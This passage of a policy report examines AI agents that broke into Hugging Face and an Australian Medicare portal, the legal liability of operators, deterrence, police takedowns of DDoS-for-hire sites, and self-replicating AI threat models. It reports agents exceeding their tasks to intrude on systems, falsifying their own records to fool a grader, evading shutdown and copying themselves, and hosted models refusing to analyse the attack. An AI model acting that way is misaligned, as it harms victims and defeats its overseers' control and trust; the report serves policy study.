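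OpenAI's cooperation mattered much more after the attack. The company had kept the transcripts, told the victim on the day it found the connection, and had the authority to stop the agents and lock away their weights.

### The same attack with an operator who does not cooperate

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. Even without a crisis or a trial, a different operator would change the practical work of finding and stopping the agents. The table repeats the steps for a careless operator who keeps no logs, a company that denies involvement and a criminal nobody can find.

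| Step | Operator keeps no logs | Operator denies involvement | Nobody can find the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim detects the attack, closes the flaws and replaces stolen keys | Works | Works | Works |
| Victim blocks the agents' connections and accounts | Works until they use others | Works until they use others | Works until they use others |
| Outside services save their records and close accounts | Works, and supplies most of the evidence | Works, and can test the denial | Works, and may be the only lead |
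| Victim and operator compare records | The operator has little to compare | Needs a court order or a seizure | Fails |
| Investigators read the agents' reasoning | Fails for everything that has already happened | Needs a seizure, before the operator deletes it | Fails |
| Somebody stops every agent | The operator can try, but may miss some | Needs a court order or a seizure | Fails, except on computers that a provider can switch off |
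| Somebody retrains the model | Possible, with little evidence of what to correct | Only if a court or government can force it | Fails |

Hugging Face's own defence would have worked just as well against any of the three. It cut the agents off a week before anyone knew whose they were, and closing a flaw keeps out every attacker who depends on it. Blocking connections is less dependable. The agents sent their commands and results through ordinary public services, including Hugging Face's own site, and blocking all of those services would also have blocked honest users.

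Police would have had evidence to follow even if OpenAI had denied everything and refused to talk. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's server, and the agents left further traces on machines and accounts belonging to other companies, whose records police could have requested. The server name alone would not prove who was responsible, because a company could claim that somebody had broken into its server and used it for the attack. These agents were also easier to investigate than a criminal's might be. They disguised some of their traffic, but they tampered with their own records to fool the automated grader, and OpenAI found little sign that they wanted to deceive people. A criminal operator could instruct agents to hide from investigators and delete whatever they left behind.

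If OpenAI had kept no transcripts, probably no one would have corrected the explanation that the agents wanted the answers. Investigators could still have shown what the agents did at Hugging Face, but not why about 700 of them had joined in. Similar attacks would then be harder to prevent, because a developer who thinks agents are stealing answers might hide the answers better, which would do little to stop agents that want to learn how the grader works.

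If a criminal running AI agents can't be found, nobody else can stop the agents. The July attack weakened partly because OpenAI had limited the agents' budgets, whereas a criminal can pay for more computing or start again with a different victim. Agents able to start copies of themselves would be even harder to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig has already documented an AI agent, which it named Jadepuffer, carrying out a ransomware attack by itself outside any laboratory's test. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Later the same month, Sysdig found a new version that targeted trained AI models on company networks. These models are expensive to replace and may have no backup. A company can protect itself against Jadepuffer by fixing security flaws and backing up its files, but the agent can still attack somebody else.

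## The Medicare portal intrusion: who can be charged when an AI agent breaks in

About three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI reported the intrusion, so investigators didn't have to work out who ran the agent, but Australian police still opened no investigation. A charge would have been difficult anyway, because hacking laws generally punish people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this.

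OpenAI had given the agent a research question about public medical spending in an internal evaluation. The model was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC).

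The agent found that it could send instructions to the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also saw unpublished government statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* notes that individual claims are kept on separate systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct implications as minor.

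### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August but did not tell Australia for another four weeks. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

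Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September. He said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to warn people even when it had only partial information. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other break-ins. Kwon described the intrusion as accidental. It may have been accidental on the company's part, but the agent had kept looking for a way in after other systems denied it access.

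A government taskforce was meant to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. In November the Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. No court has considered the question, so the lack of charges does not show that the intrusion was legal.

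### What the American hacking law requires

Much of the legal debate concerns the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their agents' victims are American. To convict someone under the Act, prosecutors have to prove both what the defendant did and their state of mind. The most general offence applies to anyone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Other offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly. Roughly, a person acts knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing, and intentionally when doing it is their purpose.

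If the Medicare portal had been American, prosecutors could easily have proved the act, because the agent ran commands on a server that nobody had allowed it to control and obtained unpublished information. They would have had more difficulty finding a person with the required state of mind. The employees who set the task wanted an answer about medical spending, and there is no sign that they knew the agent would break in to get it.

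If a human researcher had hacked the portal to finish an assignment, prosecutors could charge them because they would have acted intentionally. American courts can also attribute an employee's intent to the company if the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent does similar work but isn't an employee, and courts have no settled rule for attributing its aims to the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

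A company can't always escape liability by deliberately staying ignorant. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* in 2011 and distinguished it from carelessness. An operator who suspects that an agent is breaking into computers and switches off its logs might meet the test, but one who never thought about the risk would not.

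### From the agent to the person who altered it

The agent can't be a defendant, because AI systems are not legal persons. Convicting it would also add little, because OpenAI can stop an agent or delete a model without a court's permission, and the agent has no money to pay a fine.

The user who gives an agent its task is the easiest person to charge if the task is criminal. The American law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat the agent as a tool in such cases (*Autonomous Hacking*, 2026). The spies who directed the GTG-1002 campaign would therefore be responsible for its break-ins, even though Claude did most of the technical work. A June 2026 White House order directs prosecutors to give priority to AI-enabled intrusions but creates no new offences.

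Vague instructions are harder to judge. If a user tells an agent that is good at hacking to find a competitor's prices by whatever means it can, Alston & Bird think a court might ask whether a break-in was foreseeable enough for the user to count as having knowingly taken part. This would stretch the usual meaning of "knowingly", since foreseeing a risk is different from knowing what will happen. A request for statistics on medical spending would support this argument much less.

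The operator may know more than the user about how the agent behaves. Alston & Bird consider it relevant whether an operator ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or gave the agent excessive permissions. OpenAI was the operator in the Medicare case. Around 26 May, more than three weeks before the intrusion, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet against the rules. That incident alone would not show that OpenAI knew another agent would break into a government portal, but each further incident makes it harder for OpenAI or any other operator to call the next one unexpected. The person who ran MJ Rathbun and told it to respond without asking was clearly inattentive, but inattention alone is not wilful blindness.

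A developer that does not run the agent is less directly connected to the offence. Moonshot does not know who is running downloaded copies of Kimi K3, so it will rarely know about a particular attack in advance. OpenAI was both developer and operator in June, so a prosecutor could at least examine its decisions about the model and the test together.

Someone who alters a released model may be guilty if they use it for a crime or prepare it for somebody who will. Their guilt is less clear if they remove the model's refusals and publish the result for anyone to download. American law on accomplices generally requires that the helper meant the crime to succeed. A message offering the altered model to a ransomware gang would be strong evidence of that intent. A technical post about removing refusals would be much weaker, because researchers also remove them to test models.

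### Recklessness and negligence

A person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it without good reason. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits such a case poorly, because its provision on recklessness applies only if someone intentionally gets into a computer and then recklessly damages it. Prosecutors would therefore need a different statute to charge a company that was merely reckless about the access, or Congress would need to change this one.

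Negligence requires less, because a person can be negligent without noticing the risk at all. The question is whether they took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. American judges sometimes express the idea with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. A defendant who skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent has been careless. The formula uses foreseeable losses, so a lucky outcome like the one in Australia does not make the test safe in hindsight.

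A victim could argue that OpenAI had practical precautions, since its own later experiments suggested that the safeguards on its public products prevent most such attacks. OpenAI could answer that those experiments involved different tests and that it needed to measure the model without safeguards. That might justify removing the safeguards, but not giving the agent a connection that could reach a live government server.

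Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. In many places, the law makes the owner of a wild animal pay for the harm it causes even if the cage was locked. Under a similar rule for AI agents, victims would not have to prove what precautions a laboratory should have taken.

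Negligence claims are also limited because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, and a break-in may cause little else. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for some losses, including the cost of investigating an intrusion, but it excludes claims that software was negligently designed, which victims would have to bring under state law. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* notes that courts have not settled whether an autonomous agent counts as a defective product.

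A civil ruling involving Amazon and Perplexity suggests one way to establish knowledge. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose AI agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, with their permission. Amazon said it had told Perplexity to stop and that the access continued. A judge found Amazon likely to win on some of its claims and ordered the access to stop, though an appeals court has put the order on hold. The judge paid more attention to Amazon's withdrawal of permission than to whether a person had directed each visit. A victim who identifies a careless operator can therefore strengthen a later case by sending a clear warning, because the operator can no longer claim ignorance.

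According to Alston & Bird, a new California law also generally prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability solely on the grounds that the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. In their August *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), American state officials accuse the company of running an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" and promise "decisive action".

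### The FBI's priorities and Australia's proposed offence

FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the bureau should use its resources against people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the bureau could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then took, changed and spread.

Patel was describing priorities, which do not change the law, but his words are still reassuring for lawful developers of open-weight models. On his account, a gang's retraining of K3 would not make Moonshot a target, but the person who retrained it for the gang could be one. He presumably did not mean to exclude criminals who use somebody else's model unaltered, since fraud and hacking are crimes whatever the tool.

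Careless operators fall outside these priorities. OpenAI did not create its model to attack Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, and MJ Rathbun's operator did not need a criminal purpose to let the agent run unsupervised. One can reasonably argue for leaving such people to regulators and civil courts, because the FBI has limited staff and intentional criminals are more likely to offend again. But most victims can't investigate an intrusion the way the FBI can. A small company broken into by an unknown operator's agent may need a criminal investigation before it can learn whom to sue. At that stage the police don't know whether the operator is a criminal or was careless.

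Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. When the Associated Press reported the two men's remarks, the FBI had not announced any investigation of the companies.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case, but did not publish the review. One is to consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors of an AI company would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm, and could focus on what the company did beforehand, such as how it isolated its tests and who responded to alarms.

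The proposed offence applies to developers, so it would fit OpenAI better than a careless business that runs somebody else's model. It is also unclear how "reasonable steps" would apply to open weights. A court could decide that Moonshot acted reasonably by filtering hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, or that no precaution was enough once anyone could download and retrain the model. Officials have so far agreed only to explore the offence, and the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the legislation would also create a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

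### Whom punishment can deter

Punishing OpenAI would not undo the Medicare intrusion, but it might make OpenAI and others more careful. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea a mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a person commits an offence if the benefit $b$ is greater than the expected punishment:

$$b > p \times f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of punishment and $f$ its severity, measured in the same units as the benefit. Suppose a scam would earn $10,000 and carries a 2% chance of a penalty that the scammer would pay $200,000 to avoid. The expected punishment is $4,000, so the scam looks worthwhile. Tripling either the probability or the penalty raises the expected punishment to $12,000, which would deter this scammer.

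Becker's full model also allows for people's attitudes to risk, so the two changes need not have equal effects. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found that a higher chance of being caught deters people more reliably than a harsher sentence. Lengthening already long sentences seems to add little. Visible police in high-crime areas can have more effect, because they change what a potential offender expects to happen next.

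All of this applies to a human criminal who uses AI. The main change is that $p$ may fall when the offender moves from a hosted model to a self-run one, because there is no provider keeping logs and payment records. Nagin's evidence suggests that longer sentences for AI crime would be a poor substitute for better tracing.

A company can be deterred too, but fines matter less to a very rich one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can ever be high enough and wants the people in charge to face criminal liability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting. Criminal liability would give executives a personal reason to pay for precautions, but also to keep quiet about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

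That second incentive matters because Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. Suppose a company that finds an incident faces a penalty $r$ if it reports it, and a larger penalty $h$ if it hides it and is caught, which happens with probability $q$. Reporting is cheaper only if $r < q \times h$. If the penalty for reporting is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty for hiding the incident has to exceed $20 million. Governments can lower $r$ by protecting companies that report, raise $h$ by penalising concealment, or raise $q$ by improving their own detection. The Australian review recommends considering compulsory reporting with deadlines and legal protection for those who disclose incidents. Until such rules exist, a company that searches its old records thoroughly may look worse than one that never checks.

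Deterrence would work on a model only if the model expected a penalty, cared about it and changed its behaviour as a result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did respond to the expected rejection of their answers, and they practised falsifying their records. So some agents may react to the prospect of failure much as people do, including by trying not to get caught. But there is no evidence that prison, fines or deletion would matter to them in the way that failing the task did.

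Punishment after the fact is even less likely to work. People remember being in prison, and their friends may hear about it, but an agent that has finished its task usually keeps no memory that would let it learn from a penalty. Punishing one copy of a model also doesn't change the weights of the others. The developer could retrain the model with a penalty for breaking in, but that would be modifying its weights, and it would work only on copies whose holders agree to it. An operator could also write in the agent's instructions that hacking leads to deletion, but any improvement in behavior would come from the instruction, whether or not anyone carried out the threat.

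### Training agents to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that developers prevent the offence at the design stage by building agents that refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. It warns against "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever gives the orders and will break the law for that person. The paper argues that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons. Courts and developers would then have a standard for what an agent may do, even when a guilty mind is hard to find.

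A law-following agent in the Medicare test would have looked for published figures, stopped when it found that the rest were restricted, and reported this. Training an agent to do so takes more than a list of forbidden acts. The agent has to recognise that a server may accept a command its owner has not permitted. It may also have to decide which country's law applies. If developers make it too cautious, it could refuse legitimate work, as the hosted models did when Hugging Face asked them to analyse the attack.

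The proposal depends on a cooperating developer to do the training and on every later holder of the model to leave it in place. A criminal can remove a model's habit of obeying the law the same way as any other refusal, or choose a model that never had it. Governments could require the training in models sold within their borders, but that requirement would not apply to a gang's private copy.

It could still help with careless operators, who are hard to prosecute because they have no criminal purpose. Somebody who installs an agent and ignores it will probably not retrain it first. If MJ Rathbun's model had reliably followed the law, its operator's neglect would have mattered less. But a law-following agent may still write an insulting blog post where that is legal.

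### Giving AI systems something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, uses game theory to analyse a possible future in which AI systems pursue goals that differ from people's. People may want to switch off or retrain these systems, which may try to stop them. Each side has a reason to strike first because it can't trust the other to hold back. Both would be better off at peace, but a side that holds back alone risks being attacked.

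The proposed solution is to let such AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AIs would then both benefit from continued trade, which a conflict would end. The rights would also bring duties, since an AI that broke a contract could owe compensation. Courts could punish an AI by taking its property, which they can't do with today's agents because those agents own nothing.

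A simple calculation illustrates what the argument needs. Suppose an AI gains $g$ from lawful trade in each period and values each later period at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before. Breaking the law would bring a single gain $a$ and end all trade. Obeying pays if

$$\frac{g}{1-\delta} > a$$

With $g = 10$ and $\delta = 0.9$, lawful trade is worth 100 in total, so the AI would resist a temptation worth 50. If the AI gave no weight to the future ($\delta = 0$), trade would be worth only 10 and it would give in.

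The AI must therefore have lasting goals, care about the future and find money or other resources useful. It must also believe that people will respect its rights, because owning property gives it no incentive if its developer can delete it at any time. It does not need to be conscious or have feelings. Salib and Goldstein are writing about more capable and independent systems than the Medicare agent. That agent's task was to answer a question and, as far as anyone has shown, it had no plans beyond that, so letting it own money would not have given it a reason to stop.

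Giving agents rights could also help human criminals. A fraudster might register an agent as the owner of a business, take the profits and leave the agent with the debts. People already use shell companies this way, and courts sometimes hold the real owners responsible. Courts would have to do the same for agents, which would require finding the person behind the agent and proving that the agent's independence was a pretence.

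## Police takedowns of DDoS-for-hire websites: how long the effect lasts

When police can't charge an online offender, they can take down the websites and servers the offender uses. They have done this for years to people who sell cyberattacks, and researchers have counted the attacks before and after the takedowns. The counts show what happens when police act against offenders who can rebuild quickly, though some of the effects depended on the offenders all being human.

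A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a computer or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. DDoS-for-hire sites, known as booters, sell these attacks by subscription, starting at a few dollars a month. Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and can cut off a home connection or an unprotected website. Many customers are young gamers who want to disconnect an opponent from a game, and teenagers have used booters to disrupt online school exams. Running or using a booter is illegal in most countries, but many customers don't know this.

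### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains (web addresses) belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December and come back. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then warned them about the law.

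Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and test booters beforehand. The team hosted the page that visitors to seized domains saw, and recorded 20.7 million requests to it. A web analytics company estimated traffic to the other sites. To count attacks, the team used two networks of decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. The team also read forum posts and about 34,000 messages on the booters' Telegram channels.

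Of the 48 booters that police took down in the first wave, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, and most kept their old name and changed only the ending of the address. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. The time between registering a new domain and opening the site typically fell from eight hours in December to two in May.

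Most customers did not move to the replacement sites. The sites seized in the first wave had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and their replacements drew 80 to 90% fewer. The number of attacks fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave, but for about six weeks at most, and it hardly changed after the second.

Attack numbers also rise and fall with the seasons, so Vu and colleagues compared them with a statistical forecast. In simplified form, the model is

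$$\log(\text{expected attacks}) = \text{trend} + \text{season} + \beta \times \text{takedown}$$

where "takedown" is 1 in the weeks when the seizures may have had an effect and 0 in all others. A takedown therefore multiplies the expected number of attacks by $e^{\beta}$. For one network of decoy servers $\beta$ was −0.499, which means 39% fewer attacks than expected. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 62% fewer, so the data show a drop much more clearly than they show its size. For the booters' own totals $\beta$ was −0.138, or 13% fewer. In the second wave, none of the four sources of attack data showed a statistically significant change.

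The effect of the first wave may have been smaller still. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers also tried different start and end dates for the effect and kept those that fitted best, which tends to make an effect look larger.

Attacks could recover without the old customers returning because the two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small sites opened. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also tried at least one other, so many customers already knew where else to go. The first wave probably also drove out the less committed operators, and those who faced the second had already shown that they would rebuild.

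### Earlier interventions

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of model to compare earlier police actions. The table lists its estimates beside those of Vu and colleagues.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
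| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20 to 40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Authorities seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear change | – |

The effect lasted longest when HackForums, after a call from an FBI agent, stopped letting booters (DDoS-for-hire websites) advertise. Customers lost the one large site where they could find and compare booters. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge.

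The figures for December 2018 are disputed. Vu and colleagues put the recovery at about six weeks, not ten. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined traffic through three large networks and found that requests to the misused servers dropped sharply, but that there was no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. They concluded that seizing a booter's website does little for victims, because the misused servers stay online and other attackers can use them. One seized booter was busy again within three days at an address its operator had registered six months earlier, and customers' old passwords still worked. Collier and colleagues suggest that this study covered too few months to account for seasonal changes in attacks.

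### Why warning advertisements worked

From December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA bought Google advertisements to tell young people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the American one rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. British attacks began rising again within months of its end, and Vu and colleagues report that similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed results. The comparison with America is persuasive, but the campaign was not an experiment, and something else may have held British attacks down while it ran.

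*Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), a later study based partly on interviews, explains why a few lines of advertising text could have had this effect. Most customers are young, buy a few attacks and lose interest. They have little loyalty to other users, who often mock booting as childish. Many believe that booting is legal or that the police don't care. The advertisement contradicted both beliefs just as people first looked for a booter, and it worked even if nobody clicked on it. An NCA officer compared it to a police car driving past a burglar on his first job. Existing customers already knew where to go and didn't need to search, which would explain why attacks levelled off but did not fall.

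The researchers think the advertisements mainly corrected a mistaken belief that booting was harmless and allowed, and they doubt that this was deterrence in the usual sense. Reports of prison sentences had no consistent effect, and booter operators told the researchers that people who got caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid.

Some operators gave up after takedowns. Running a booter's servers is tedious work that earns little respect, and one former server manager said the work was no longer worth the risk after the 2018 seizures. Smaller booters often resell attacks from larger ones, so when one manager quits, several sites may stop working.

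### Operation Endgame

Since 2024 police in Europe and North America have run a much larger campaign, Operation Endgame, against botnets (networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely) and other malicious software. In the first action, in May 2024, police seized over 2,000 domains and made four arrests, according to Fortune (2024). A year later they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued warrants for 20 suspects, according to CyberScoop's *Large-scale sting tied to Operation Endgame disrupts ransomware infrastructure*. In November 2025 they took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers, by SC Media's count, but Cyber Daily lists only one arrest.

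The June 2026 action described in Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) disabled 326 servers and 142 domains. The Operation Endgame website presents it as a change of strategy, in which police and companies try to break the whole chain of services behind an attack at once. Microsoft, for example, acted at the same time against Amadey, which gets into computers, and StealC, which steals the passwords stored on them.

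These figures count what police seized, not how much crime they prevented, so they can't be compared directly with the booter studies. How soon the malware returned is better evidence. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a newsletter that also covers Endgame, notes that SystemBC was back within three months, Bumblebee within five and DanaBot within six. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, which has to be done repeatedly.

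Uren still thinks the campaign is worthwhile. Criminals have to spend time replacing the tools they lose, and police have taken action against some of them again after they rebuilt. He cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that takedowns also spread distrust, so some sellers now restrict who can buy from them. Police can also repair machines that criminals have taken over. In the June action, Dutch police removed malicious code from 14,971 websites.

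### Which effects would carry over to AI

Seizing equipment carries over best to AI systems, because it works whatever the offender thinks or feels. A model has to run on a computer, and it stops when police switch that computer off. But the FBI mainly seized the booters' web addresses. A booter needs an address that customers can find, so police can find it too. An AI agent that breaks into computers by itself has no customers to attract, so it may have no address to seize. The finding of Kopp and colleagues also suggests that closing an agent's accounts achieves little if the computers it runs on, or the flaws it exploits, remain available.

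A loss of reputation would hurt an AI system only if it needed other people's trust. A gang that rents out hacking agents could lose customers after a takedown, as the booters did, but an agent that steals money directly would have no customers. Ransomware victims are less likely to pay if they doubt that they will get their files back, so a ransomware agent such as Jadepuffer might depend on its reputation even if it doesn't take that reputation into account.

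Fear is the effect of takedowns least likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent does not become afraid when police seize a similar agent's server, and it will learn of the seizure only if somebody tells it or it reads the news. Months after the first wave of takedowns, one automated customer was still sending a seized booter requests for three-hour attacks on the same few targets, apparently because nobody had noticed that the site was gone. A more capable agent would probably notice and look for another supplier. It might also avoid a service it predicted was a police trap, even without fear.

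The advertisements would probably fail to deter an AI system for a different reason. They told young people something new, whereas a model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, repeatedly states that DDoS attacks are illegal. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

People who run AI systems may still respond to a warning. A careless operator, like a booter's first-time customer, doesn't think of what they are doing as serious crime. A notice that appears when someone installs an agent, or searches for a model that doesn't refuse requests, would be cheap to try. It would presumably have little effect on professional criminals.

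Arrests did little to reduce attacks even when the offenders were human. Collier and colleagues identified 45 arrests in five campaigns, and the three campaigns with 38 of those arrests had no significant effect on the number of attacks. An arrest does keep that operator from reopening the next day. But if the operator runs AI agents, they may carry on after the arrest until someone finds the computers they run on or their rental ends, and there may be no one to arrest if nobody directs the system.

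### Where AI could be harder or easier to stop

The booter studies could overstate how well takedowns would work against AI. Nearly half of the booters in the first wave never returned, partly because the people running them got scared or tired of the work. An AI agent would not tire of registering domains and setting up servers. Human criminals could also give these chores to an agent, which would remove one of the reasons they quit. Copies of an AI system could spread faster than police remove them, whereas a booter that loses its site has to win back its customers.

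Booters and AI systems also differ in the harm they can do. Most booter attacks are brief and minor, so six weeks with fewer of them is a real benefit, especially during the school holidays, when attacks increase. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the study by Vu and colleagues, argues that reducing booters to a niche service for committed criminals would be a success. With AI systems that can break into hospitals or banks, committed criminals are the main worry, and one surviving copy could do serious damage.

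In other respects, an AI system could be easier to stop than a booter. A booter operator who loses a domain can buy another for a few dollars and be back within hours, but someone who loses the computers running a model as large as Kimi K3 has to spend over £200,000 on new ones or find another company to rent from. This doesn't apply to small models, which run on ordinary machines. A pause in attacks can also do more good against an AI intruder, because victims can use it to fix the flaws the agent exploited. Booter victims usually have no flaw to fix, since the attack works by filling their connection.

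Police would also find it harder to tell whether a takedown of AI systems had worked. Booters publish their own attack totals, and decoy servers record many of their attacks. There is no similar reporting for self-run models, and a victim may not realise that an AI system was involved. If incidents became rarer after a seizure, police could not easily tell whether the agents had stopped or become better at hiding.

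## Self-copying AI: when offenders multiply faster than police can remove them

After a takedown, police have to watch for an operator who rebuilds. If an AI system could copy itself, new copies could also appear while police were still removing the old ones. METR, two of whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, described this danger in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat.

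In the scenario, a capable model gets out of its developer's control through publication, theft or escape. Agents running on it then earn money, spend it on computers and start more copies on them. They also keep enough copies out of the authorities' reach to survive attempts to shut them down. METR's example of criminal income is business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or executive to get a company to pay the wrong account. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

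Air and colleagues estimate that a processor that can run a small but capable model rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $8,800 to $17,500 a year. At those prices, $100 million would keep between 5,700 and 11,400 copies running all year. The same money would run only 1,400 to 2,300 copies of a model that needs two faster processors, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth, but its researchers disagreed about how large such a population would become, and METR gave the scenario lower priority than other dangers. That ranking is defensible, because a gang with an open-weight model can commit the same frauds today without waiting for an agent to escape, and legitimate companies would own far more computing power than the runaway copies. The big developers have also lowered the subject's priority. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety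 policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

A careless company could also start such a population accidentally. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep running after the task they were deployed for has ended. The organisation believes it has shut them down, but some remain active, and outsiders can still trace their actions to the organisation. Police could then question its staff, but perhaps nobody there could stop the agents.

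### How much of this current models can do

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the program that turns them into an agent, and the software both need to run. An agent that can copy only its instructions and depends on a hosted model is much easier to stop, because the provider can cut off every copy at once.

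The UK's AI Security Institute separately tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself, with tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing from a cloud provider. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. The institute thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. It also warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate or would try to.

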